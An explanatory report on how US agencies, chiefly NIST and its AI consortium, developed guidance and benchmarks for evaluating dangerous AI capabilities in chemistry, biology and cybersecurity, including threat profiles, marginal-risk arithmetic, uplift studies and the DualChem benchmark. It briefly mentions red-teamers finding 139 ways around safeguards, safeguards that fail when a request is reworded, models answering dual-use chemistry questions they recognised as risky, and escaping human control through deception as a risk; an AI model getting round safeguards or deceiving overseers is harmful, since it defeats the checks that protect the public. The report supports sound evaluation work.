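# Benchmarks and guidance for identifying and evaluating potentially harmful AI capabilities

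## The 2023 task and the bodies that took it on

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Developers run these tests to compare their products. Governments now run them too, because some capabilities of strong models, such as finding flaws in software or troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, could cause serious harm if misused.

In the United States, this work began on 2 November 2023, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, published a two-page notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), invited companies, universities and nonprofits to join a new body, AISIC, and set it nine tasks. The second was to "develop guidance and benchmarks for identifying and evaluating AI capabilities", especially those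 that "could potentially cause harm".

### Where the wording came from

Item 2 comes from the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden had signed three days earlier. Section 4.1(a)(i)(C) gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to launch "an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities". This initiative was also to focus on capabilities for harm, and the order gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples.

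When NIST restated the task in its own notice, it left out the order's two examples and replaced "auditing" with "identifying". The second change arguably made the task bigger, because an auditor can check a model against an existing list of harmful capabilities, while someone identifying them must first work out what belongs on the list. The order set a 270-day deadline, 26 July 2024, for launching the initiative but none for finishing a benchmark.

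Biden's order also defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities; and escaping human control through deception. The definition is based on what a model is able to do, so a model meets it even if its provider has added safeguards that prevent ordinary users from putting it to dangerous uses.

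### Why this was a measurement problem

NIST wrote in the notice that it wanted a "new measurement science" for AI. The precedents its advisers had in mind help explain why. At a workshop in November 2023, Tabassi and Taylor, in *A USAISI Workshop*, presented the new consortium alongside older ones such as Genome in a Bottle, which characterises benchmark human genomes. A sequencing laboratory can check its readings against such a genome because the right answer is known, but there is no equivalent reference for checking whether an AI model can help a novice make a toxin.

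Without one, two competent evaluators can test the same model and get different scores. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max" can change its score, and that evaluators do not always report the setting. Better reporting would expose that kind of difference, but it would not settle the harder question of whether two tests measure the same thing.

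A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical virology. It is the main project that the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio reports in *2025 in Review*. Dual-use means useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. NIST's 2024 request for public comment, *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models*, lists protein design tools among the software that can speed up drug discovery and could also help someone design a more virulent pathogen or toxin.

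Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with the tools they had before. Measuring it requires human subjects. In a 2024 notice to potential contractors, NIST describes a study in which non-experts attempt expert-level laboratory procedures, some with AI assistance and some without, and evaluators compare the results. In red-teaming, people play the attacker to test whether safeguards hold. The executive order defines it more broadly to include any structured search for flaws. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, as part of a NIST programme. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, and NIST never published the results.

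These measurements capture a model's capabilities, not the risk it poses. If a model answers hard virology questions better than most virologists, the danger still depends on whether an attacker could have found the same answers in a textbook, whether the attacker can get the materials and do the bench work, and whether the provider's filters would block the request. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) say that showing a model raises biological risk requires both a sound theory of how it would do so and a robust way to test that theory. A benchmark score alone provides neither the theory nor the test.

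Conversely, a safer product can look like a weaker model. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that some newer models score below older ones from the same family on biology tests because their providers have trained or filtered them to refuse risky questions. It would be a mistake to read the lower scores as lost ability, because the ability could resurface if someone removed the safeguards.

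### How the consortium worked

AISIC was set up to involve outside organizations in the work of the US AI Safety Institute, a new office within NIST that the Biden administration announced in the same month as the notice. The institute also had its own staff and planned to test leading models directly.

An organisation joined by sending a letter of interest, and NIST accepted complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. Each new member then signed the same Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. Members were to contribute expertise, models, data, products or meeting space. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched the consortium on 8 February 2024 with more than 200 members, as Mission Critical's *White House Announces Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* reported. It had more than 280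 by June and more than 290 by December.

The November 2023 workshop had proposed four working groups, including one on "Evaluating AI Capabilities" that would cover red-teaming, pre-deployment testing and monitoring after release. By the following summer there were five, which Tabassi (2024), in *AI Innovation Lab*, lists as risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. Item 2 fit best with the capability evaluations group, but red-teaming, one of the main ways of probing a dangerous model, now belonged to a separate group.

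### What came out of it

There is little public information about that group's work. The best evidence is NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, which describes the consortium's first in-person meeting, at the University of Maryland on 7 December 2024. Members presented work on how to evaluate the misuse of foundation models for chemical and biological harm, with takeaways on capability assessment, threat modelling (working out who might misuse a model, and how) and evaluation methodology. The summary doesn't include the takeaways themselves, so it is of little use to an evaluator.

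FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, from May 2026, makes the same complaint about the whole consortium, that the agency had not shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST had promised in 2023 that the work would be "open and transparent". There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2024) warned NIST that datasets for red-teaming chemical and biological models could themselves become hazardous information. That is a reason to withhold test questions and answers, but hardly a reason to withhold a list of meetings or a general account of method.

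NIST did publish things in answer to the order, mostly through other channels. On a page about the assignment, NIST's *Launch an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks*, the agency lists four products from 2024:

- a draft on managing misuse risk, NIST AI 800-1
- Dioptra, free software for measuring how attacks degrade an AI system's performance
- ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a programme for testing AI in realistic social settings
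- a challenge for generative AI systems

Only the first deals directly with dangerous capabilities. NIST also credits its Generative AI Public Working Group, which dates from June 2023, with supporting the assignment, but does not mention the consortium.

The institute issued the October 2024 request for comment, which shows that many basic questions were still open a year after the order. It covered specialised chemical and biological models, meaning software that analyses, predicts or generates molecular sequences, structures or functions. NIST asked what benchmarks existed for these models' dual-use capabilities, whether methods for testing general chatbots would carry over to different architectures, and how far one method could serve many types of model. It also asked how to evaluate a tool built for legitimate purposes that might produce harmful designs. Comments were due by 3 December.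 One respondent, EBRC, urged the government to prioritise uplift evaluations.

While those answers were coming in, the institute was already seeking contractors to build the tests. The contractor notice, with replies due on 13 November 2024, quoted the executive order's evaluation task as its justification and was much more concrete than the plenary summary. NIST wanted question sets for automated testing, red-teaming, human uplift studies in laboratories, and new benchmarks based on the results of those studies. It named eight kinds of capability to test, among them automating laboratory work, helping someone evade biosecurity measures, and supplying the tacit knowledge that experimenters usually learn through lab work.

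### The order goes, the contracts continue

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and with it the legal instruction behind item 2, but the chemical and biological work continued. In August 2025 NIST awarded the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, a contract whose title closely matches the task, *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025). Two months later Signature Science (2025), a Texas consultancy, announced an agreement worth up to $3 million to develop benchmarks in the same area. The company cited a new source of authority, America's AI Action Plan, which the White House had released in July.

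Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, between the revocation and these contracts, dropping the word "safety". MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his complaint that national security had been a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and his promise in the same statement that CAISI would keep commercial systems secure. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, found the language somewhat contradictory and read the change as a move from safety to "secure innovation".

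By October 2026 the office had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On its CAISSI web page, NIST gives the office the job of leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's order had given the first two as examples, and chemical weapons are an addition.

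### The consortium's second life

In the Federal Register of 29 May 2026, NIST (2026) renamed the consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, revised its research scope and invited new members. The notice keeps the 2023 statement of purpose but cuts some words, so the new measurement science is now to promote "the development and use of AI" instead of the "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI".

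NIST announced six task groups on the same day. The table sets each against item 2.

| Task group | Its work | Bearing on item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Draft | Early drafts of standards for checking that a system meets its requirements and suits its intended use | Indirect: concerns fitness for purpose, not misuse |
| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | A tool kit for assessing risks and impacts, for the ARIA programme | Indirect |
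| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | Finding and ranking the gaps and open questions in evaluation science | Direct for guidance, but with no focus on harm |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations | With the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA: work on misinformation, data leaks, faulty reasoning and attacks | Slight: the aim is reliable models for intelligence analysts |
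| AI Documentation Cards | Templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests | Indirect: helps with reporting |
| Chemical and Biological Security (restarted) | Sharing insights on new measurement and evaluation approaches | Direct: the one group devoted to a harmful capability |

The word "evaluation" has largely been kept, but only one of the six groups has kept the focus on harm. Even that group, now restarted, has a less ambitious aim. It is to "share insights", whereas the 2023 task was to develop guidance and benchmarks. This may be realistic, since contractors and CAISI now build the tests, but no task group is explicitly assigned to produce a benchmark for a dangerous capability.

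Cybersecurity, the other example in Biden's order, has no task group. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), an automated digest of the notice, includes it in a longer list of focus areas, along with "ChemBio" and evaluation methods. The digest also mentions separate groups for national security research, which NIST would open to members at its sole discretion and under extra security rules.

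The White House made a firmer commitment on cybersecurity a few days later, in early June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to develop benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The order also asks companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, as NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports. The benchmarks are to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models" under the order, according to ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). The order therefore revives the cybersecurity half of the 2023 task, outside the consortium.

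The consortium is, if anything, less transparent than before. In July 2026, NIST expected work to resume "in earnest" in August, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs*. The amended research agreement limits members to one approved paragraph about their participation and requires them to send any op-ed to NIST for clearance. NIST says on its application page, last updated on 20 October 2026, that it will give members the complete list of activities, with goals and outcomes. The page also lists the expertise NIST wants. Since 2023, NIST has kept measurement, psychometrics and test methods on that list, added security vulnerabilities, and removed AI safety and red-teaming.

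## Deciding which capabilities to test

NIST's fullest public method for deciding which capabilities to test is in the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), by the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Misuse risk is the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm, for example by getting its help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for companies that develop large general-purpose models, but it also points outside evaluators to the parts they need.

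The draft has seven objectives:

1. Identify potential misuse risk.
2. Plan to manage that risk.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary.
4. Measure the misuse risk of planned deployments.
5. Mitigate the risk before deployment.
6. Monitor and respond to misuse.
7. Disclose how the organisation manages the risk.

Evaluators mostly identify and measure risk. The institute divides this work into four steps: forecasting the model's capabilities, writing threat profiles, assessing the risk of each, and testing.

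### Forecasts and threat profiles

Before the new model exists, the developer identifies proxy models, the institute's term for models already in use that are likely to have similar capabilities. It then collects evidence on how useful they are for harmful or dual-use tasks, how often people misuse them and how well their safeguards work. Widely used and well-studied models make the best comparisons, but weaker ones can help too. If a weaker model already poses some risk, the developer should prioritize measuring that risk in the new one.

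These forecasts are uncertain, especially when the new model differs a lot from its predecessors. If the developer can't rule out that the model will need stronger safeguards, the institute suggests testing it more often during development.

Next, the developer should write threat profiles before training the model and record why the list covers enough threats. Each profile describes who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they must complete, where the model helps, and the harm that follows. One capability may need several profiles, since a criminal group and a nation state would use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways.

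The chain of tasks is the most useful part for an evaluator because it shows which tasks currently stop a would-be attacker, and which of those a model could make easier. The capabilities most worth testing are the ones that would help with those tasks. Knowing that a model is good at virology isn't enough to decide what to test.

### Marginal risk, with an example

For each profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The institute wants this estimate to cover marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, including other AI models and ordinary software. The estimate should also account for how many people might attempt the harm and for obstacles such as controls on materials.

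Suppose a harmful plan needs five steps, each with an independent 30% chance of success. The chance of completing the plan is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If a model raises the chance of success to 60% for two of the steps, the chance of completing the plan becomes 0.6² × 0.3³, or 0.97%, which is four times the baseline but still below 1%. Whether that is alarming depends on the harm and on how many groups try. With 1,000 attempts, the expected number of successes would rise from about two to about ten.

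A high score on one step is weak evidence that a model greatly raises the overall chance of success. If the model made a single step certain to succeed and left the other four alone, the overall chance would be 0.81%, which is lower than when it doubled the odds on two steps. The benefit also depends on how often people succeed at that step without the model. If people with a textbook and a search engine already succeed 90% of the time, a model with the same perfect benchmark score would improve the overall chance by only about 11% in relative terms.

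The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. Suppose instead that 30% of groups are experts who succeed at every step, and the other 70% fail at every step. Each step still has a 30% success rate, but the overall chance is now 30%. If a model helps some of the novices through two steps, raising the success rate on those steps to 60%, the overall chance doesn't change, because the novices still fail at the other three. Separate tests of each step would produce the same numbers as in the first example. An evaluator would have to follow the same people through the whole chain to tell the two cases apart.

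If each group gets three independent tries at every step, the baseline rises to about 12%, and the model raises it to about 25%. The model then only doubles the risk, but the absolute increase is far larger than without retries. Assessors should therefore report both the ratio and the absolute change, and explain how they treat repeated attempts.

### Cheap tests first

Once the developer has a model to test, the institute suggests starting with automated or other inexpensive tests to see whether the model lacks the dangerous capability. If the results are inconclusive or worrying, the evaluator then uses more precise and expensive tests.

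Evaluators can use easy tasks to screen for harmful capabilities because failure on an easy task is good evidence that the model would also fail a harder one of the same kind. Success is much weaker evidence that the model could do the harder task. A screening test should therefore be easier than the real misuse, and evaluators must make a serious effort to get the model's best performance (elicitation), because a failure may otherwise only reflect a poor prompt.

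Cheap screening becomes less useful as models improve, however. The institute warned as early as January 2025 that the best models often matched human experts on simple chemical and biological tasks. If every strong model passes a screening test, the test can't rule out dangerous capabilities in any of them, so evaluators of the most capable models will often have to go straight to the expensive stage.

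Developers can save money by comparing a new model with a proxy model that someone has already studied in depth. The institute's example of this is weak, because a model can score well below a dangerous model and still be dangerous. In the example, a hypothetical model A has given people substantial help in a laboratory study, and model B scores much lower than A on troubleshooting questions, so a developer might conclude that B's risk is manageable. The argument would be much stronger if the study had found that A gave little help.

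Capability tests don't show whether safeguards work, so the institute treats red-teaming as a separate practice. It suggests testing the model both with and without its safeguards, and giving the red team at least as much information as an attacker would have.

### Choosing a kind of test

Appendix C of the draft sets out five characteristics of measurement tasks. An evaluator can use them as a checklist when designing a test or reading someone else's results.

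| Characteristic | Options | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Questions; questions with tools; a computer system; interaction with people; physical work; a simulation | Tools can make a test more realistic |
| Grading | A known right answer; a rubric; a measurable effect, such as working software | AI graders can add errors to rubric scoring |
| The model's role | Working alone, or assisting a person | Some tasks don't split neatly between person and model |
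| Conclusion | Absolute performance, or performance relative to another model or to people | A relative result needs separate evidence about the comparison |
| Relationship to the misuse task | Close match; safe proxy; subtask; task needing similar skills; simpler task | The looser the relationship, the larger the possible error |

The last row largely determines what a result can prove. A close match might be an authorised attempt to break into a real computer system. A safe proxy task keeps the technical difficulty but removes the danger, for example by using a harmless biological agent with similar properties. Success on either kind of task is fairly direct evidence of a dangerous capability.

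Failing a subtask is more informative than passing it. The institute notes that a model that does badly on one part of a task is unlikely to complete the whole. This holds for a model working alone, but a person who is already competent at that part could do it themselves and use the model for the rest. Evaluators should therefore check whether the threat profile assumes an autonomous model or one that assists a person before they treat a failed subtask as reassuring.

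### Chemical and biological misuse

Appendix D applies the method to chemical and biological weapons. Its example actors, apart from states, are an organised violent group with some money and perhaps access to facilities, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Evaluators can compare them by skill, time, access to materials and ability to use AI models.

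The institute then divides the obstacles these actors face into three kinds. Technical barriers include a lack of hands-on laboratory knowledge. Operational barriers include getting equipment and money and passing suppliers' checks on customers. Motivational barriers include fear of getting caught and the belief that the project is too difficult. Models can probably help most with technical barriers, but they could also weaken motivational ones by making a complicated project look manageable. A question-and-answer benchmark would not measure that effect, which is one reason the institute suggests that uplift studies also measure changes in participants' confidence.

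For deciding what to test, the most practical part is a table of capabilities, which the institute sorts by how much legitimate use they have:

- **Many legitimate uses, some potential for misuse:** bringing together scientific knowledge.
- **Significant legitimate uses, serious potential for harm:** laboratory assistance, laboratory automation, acquiring or synthesising agents, and designing agents or testing them by computer.
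- **Few or no legitimate uses:** turning agents into weapons or spreading them, and getting around biosecurity controls.

The institute adds that placing these capabilities along the path in a threat profile may be more useful than treating them separately. The five-step example supports this, since a capability matters more when it helps with a step that usually stops people.

This area has four main kinds of evaluation. Automated benchmarks use hundreds or thousands of questions to cover many topics. In assistant tasks, the model gives practical guidance on a specific job, and graders judge whether it would work. Experts can also explore the model's abilities in open-ended conversation. Finally, uplift studies range from computer-based tasks to planning an entire project on paper to real laboratory work.

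Laboratory work usually gives the most reliable evidence, but it is slow, expensive and potentially dangerous. The institute suggests using its results to design cheaper tests. A developer could run a laboratory study once a year, identify which capabilities made the biggest difference, and build automated benchmarks around those. This seems a better basis for a benchmark than a list of topics that experts find worrying, though someone still has to pay for the laboratory study.

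The institute also recommends looking closely at the participants who do best. A few people who gain a lot from a model could pose a serious risk even if the average gain is small. When tests give conflicting results, evaluators should lean towards caution, because wrongly concluding that a model lacks a dangerous capability could lead to serious harm.

Companies need help with some of this from government agencies, which hold sensitive information about threat actors and past incidents. The institute suggests that these agencies supply developers with suitable threat profiles. Even with that help, the baseline risk will be hard to estimate because there is little historical data on chemical and biological attacks.

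### Cyber misuse

In cybersecurity, covered in Appendix E, evaluators can draw on more prior work. Security specialists classify attackers by motive and sophistication and have detailed descriptions of the stages of an attack. The institute recommends using this work to find the bottlenecks that a model might remove.

It describes three ways a model could increase harm. Automation lets existing attackers carry out more attacks with the same resources. Attainment, the institute's word for greater success, lets them use more effective techniques. Accessibility lets more people carry out attacks.

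The draft includes an example of how to estimate the marginal risk from automation. Suppose a model takes over a task that accounts for 20% of the time an attacker spends on each operation. Each operation now takes 80% as long, so the attacker can carry out 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm rises in proportion, total harm is 1.25 times the baseline, so the marginal risk is 0.25 times the baseline.

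The institute acknowledges that the proportional rise is only a starting point. The true increase may be smaller if the extra targets are harder to break into, or larger if cheap attacks attract new attackers. For rare disasters, which have no steady baseline of incidents, the institute suggests multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood.

Evaluators can also test many cyber capabilities directly, by giving a model realistic but isolated systems to attack. A common format is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. Many of these challenges come from human competitions and are smaller and tidier than real software, so the institute considers them useful mainly for comparisons. If a model fails at challenges that experts solve quickly, it will probably fail at real tasks that take them much longer.

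A set of cyber tests needs to cover a broad range of skills, because skill at finding one type of software flaw may be a poor predictor of skill at finding another. It also needs tasks hard enough that better models can still improve their scores. The pass mark should depend on the threat profile, because some attackers can tolerate many failed attempts while others need a method that works the first time. Tests of social engineering, where the attacker manipulates people, are less mature because they need human subjects.

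### What changed between the drafts

The institute published its first draft in July 2024 and the second in January 2025, after comments from more than 70 experts. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main changes. The second draft adds three appendices, on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse. It also puts more emphasis on marginal risk and on developers who release their models openly, and gives advice to other companies in the supply chain, such as cloud providers.

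In the first draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), developers write threat profiles before they forecast capabilities. The second draft reverses the order so that the forecast can shape the profiles.

The other change is more debatable. The first draft told developers to set a threshold of unacceptable risk for each threat profile. The second replaces this with matching expected capabilities to suitable safeguards, and mentions the organisation's "risk tolerances" only as something to consider. This gives developers more flexibility but makes it harder for an outsider to judge whether a test result should have stopped a release.

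Several of the comments concerned evaluation. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, welcomed the first draft's clear account of the limits of current measurement, including the uncertain link between a measured capability and real harm. The second draft keeps that account and adds a recommendation to consider how immature some methods are when interpreting results.

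METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wanted more guidance on elicitation and on robust safeguards, according to Pulse Augur, a news aggregator. The second draft offers much more guidance on elicitation. Its cyber appendix recommends practising on a separate set of similar tasks, reading transcripts to learn why the model failed, and giving the model the tools a human expert would use.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, criticised limiting the scope to deliberate misuse. The institute largely kept that scope, and the second draft explicitly excludes accidental harm to public safety. The chemical and biological appendix makes a small exception, suggesting that organisations may also consider unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise.

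Johns Hopkins raised two concerns about biology. One was about specialised biological models, which remain outside the draft's scope, although a general-purpose model's ability to operate such tools is within it. The other was that a test could resemble dangerous work so closely that it became dangerous itself. The second draft is clearer on this point. It recommends using harmless substitutes for work on dangerous agents rather than tasks that closely match it, and warns that published results could reveal sensitive information.

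The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) requested a way to report misuse after release and attention to systems in which several AI agents interact. The second draft recommends that developers take reports from the public, whereas the first covered only reports from employees and contractors. It discusses agents that carry out cyberattacks but makes no recommendation about misuse spreading through a network of agents. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

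### Difficulties the institute left open

The second draft lists seven unsolved difficulties:

- **General-purpose models:** people can use a model in areas its developer never considered.
- **Risk beyond the model:** harm often also requires materials, infrastructure or physical work, and attackers may already have better tools.
- **Prediction:** more data or computing power often improves performance, but doesn't reliably show which dangerous capabilities will appear.
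- **Imitating attackers:** evaluators may lack an attacker's time, resources or specialist knowledge, and a realistic imitation could be unsafe or unethical.
- **Generalisation:** a model that does well on one task may do badly on another that looks similar, so a cheap benchmark can raise an alarm that a more realistic test doesn't confirm.
- **Scarce expertise:** few people understand some of these threats, and much of the relevant information is secret.
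- **Fragile safeguards:** a model that refuses a harmful request may comply when someone rewords it, and there are few good ways to test safeguards under real conditions.

More funding would help with the shortage of experts and the cost of realistic tests. Imitating attackers is a harder problem, because a test generally becomes both more informative and more dangerous as it gets closer to real misuse. Safe proxy tasks are a compromise, but experts still have to judge whether success on them would carry over to real misuse.

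### Status in late 2026

NIST AI 800-1 still appears to be a draft. Comments on the second version closed on 15 March 2025, and there is no sign that NIST has since published a final version or withdrawn it. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) describes it as an active initiative as of August 2025, which is consistent with this but weak evidence. NIST has meanwhile released later documents in the same series, including NIST AI 800-3 on the statistics of evaluations.

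President Trump's revocation of the 2023 executive order removed one of the legal bases that the NIST AI 800-1 draft cites, and the source of its definition of a dual-use foundation model. Evaluators can still apply the draft's method because its glossary includes the definition. The guidance is voluntary and NIST has not made it final, so a developer that claims to follow it should say which draft it used.

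NIST is drafting newer guidance, SP 2400-801, for at least one part of the method. The comment period for the first draft runs from 24 November 2026 to 22 February 2027. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" presumably stands for super intelligence, as in CAISSI's name. It is unclear whether the new document will replace any of AI 800-1.

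## Building, running and reporting a test

An evaluator uses a threat profile to choose which step of a harmful plan to test, then decides whether to ask the model questions, have it carry out a task itself, or study people who use it.

Question benchmarks are cheap and make models easy to compare because every model gets the same questions. They mostly measure what a model knows and how well it reasons about written problems, so a high score does not show whether anyone could act on the answers.

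In an agent task, the model uses software tools over many steps to reach a goal, such as breaking into a test network. Success is more direct evidence of a capability than a correct answer to a question, because the model has done the work instead of describing it. Failure may not mean the model lacks the capability, since a broken tool or too little computing time could also cause it.

Agents also vary from one run to the next. Princeton University researchers point out in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that an agent with an average success rate of 70% may always fail on the same tasks, or it may fail unpredictably on different ones. The difference matters a lot for misuse, because with three independent tries at each task, the unpredictable agent would succeed at least once on 97% of them (1 − 0.3³), while the other would stay at 70%. Evaluators can only tell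 the two apart by repeating each task, and the Princeton group ran each one five times.

Only an uplift study measures what people gain from a model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared how novices with language models and novices with only the internet performed on eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks. Scale AI, a testing company that ran the study with SecureBio and academics from Oxford and Berkeley, reports that the novices with models consistently did better and beat trained experts on several benchmarks. "In silico" means the work took place on computers, so the study is good evidence that models help novices with analysis and planning but weak evidence about whether they help novices grow or handle a virus.

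### Defining the objective

CAISI's main guidance on question benchmarks and other automatically graded tests is NIST AI 800-2, a draft from January 2026 that is voluntary to follow. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists the draft's three stages: defining the objective and choosing a benchmark, implementing and running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

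Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version. *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still cites the initial draft. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, includes the European Union and nine countries, among them the United States and Britain.

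In the first stage, evaluators write down the capability they want to measure and how they will use the result. They then check what each candidate benchmark measures, and whether it tests that capability directly or only a proxy for it. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that CAISI considers automated benchmarks best suited to structured tasks with stable, verifiable answers. These benchmarks work less well when the task is subjective or involves people.

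For dangerous capabilities, the objective should also draw on the threat profile. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends stating how the model changes the attack's speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. Doing so makes it much easier to choose a relevant benchmark.

DualChem, which Scale AI released on 28 October 2026, is a useful example because its results measure several different things. Its 600 chemistry questions, on subjects including molecular design, synthesis and purification, could come from either an honest researcher or someone planning harm. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) says that chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, developed the questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them.

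Scale built DualChem under a 2025 research agreement with NIST's testing centre, which helped set the benchmark's scope. Scale's policy chief told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

Scale tested the capabilities of more than 30 models. On average they answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. Scale also found that models often recognised a question as dual-use but answered it anyway, and their ratings of how dual-use a question was agreed only weakly with experts' ratings. Sehwag told FedScoop that she had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they didn't.

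Refusal results measure safeguards, so an evaluator should keep them separate from accuracy results and check that the scoring doesn't count a refusal as a wrong answer.

On DualChem, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without a language model and about 48% with one, an uplift of 16 percentage points. Sehwag doesn't say in the announcement how many people took part or whether Scale assigned them to groups at random, and both affect how reliable the result is. If the same people answered first without help and then with it, practice could explain some of the gain.

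The number of participants matters more than the number of answers, because answers from the same person aren't independent. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. With 20 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 10 points, so a 16-point gain would be convincing. With five in each group, the margin would be about 22 points, so the same gain could easily be due to chance.

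The participants weren't complete novices, so the result fits a threat profile involving a trained chemist better than one involving an amateur. Their assisted score was well below the best model's score. If they had access to a model that strong and faced comparable questions, they weren't using its full capability.

### Running the test

The second stage starts with a protocol, which sets out the prompts, settings, tools and scoring. CAISI wants results that are comparable across models, conditions that resemble real use, reasonable costs and, when the objective requires it, the best performance the model can achieve.

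These aims can conflict. The same prompt may suit one model and confuse another, so giving it to every model may be less fair than it looks. As a compromise, the network sensibly suggests always scoring answers the same way but adapting the prompts if the aim is to find out what each model can do. Misuse tests usually have that aim, since a determined attacker would adapt prompts too.

The network's document is for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests, and its most useful advice is about elicitation. Evaluators try a prompt or setting, look at the effect, and record what they changed and why. They should never tune the prompts on the questions that produce the final score, because the prompts may then fit the quirks of those questions. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends dividing the questions into three separate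 sets:

- two to five questions for exploring how the model behaves
- 70–80% of the questions for tuning the prompts and settings
- 20–30% for the final score, which evaluators leave untouched until tuning is over

On a benchmark the size of DualChem, these proportions would leave only 150 questions for the final score, so a score of 67% would have a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way. Tuning on about 100 questions and keeping 500 for the final score would cut the margin to about 4 points. The network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets matters more.

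Several settings can change a score. More reasoning effort usually raises it but costs more. The company that hosts the model may lower it by limiting how much text the model can read at once or by running a compressed version that performs worse. Results can vary between runs even at a "temperature" of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's answers. Evaluators should record whether safeguards were on and any attempts to get around them.

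When a question has no simple right answer, evaluators often have another AI model grade the response against a rubric. The network recommends checking a representative sample of these grades against human judgements. It also advises starting with small runs to catch bugs, and keeping the full logs of both the tested model and the grader.

### How a test can mislead

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. The evidence is often in the transcripts, where the model misreads the instructions, gives its answer in the wrong format or subtly refuses. A score well below the developer's own score is another warning sign, though the company hosting the model may be the cause. An evaluator who looks only at the average score will probably miss these problems.

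Contamination inflates scores. If a model has seen the questions or answers in training, its score partly reflects memory. Testers can check for this by writing new questions of similar difficulty and seeing whether the score drops. Scale kept DualChem's questions private to prevent the problem. A testing programme that NIST launched in July 2026 also uses data that developers haven't seen, and will at first cover models that process images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

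Outsiders can't check a benchmark's questions for errors if the questions are private. The Princeton researchers found grading mistakes in τ-bench, a public test of customer-service agents. On a subset of tasks without the known mistakes, almost every agent looked better at predicting its own failures. A developer could catch some errors like these in a private benchmark by letting a few trusted outsiders inspect it, without making the questions public.

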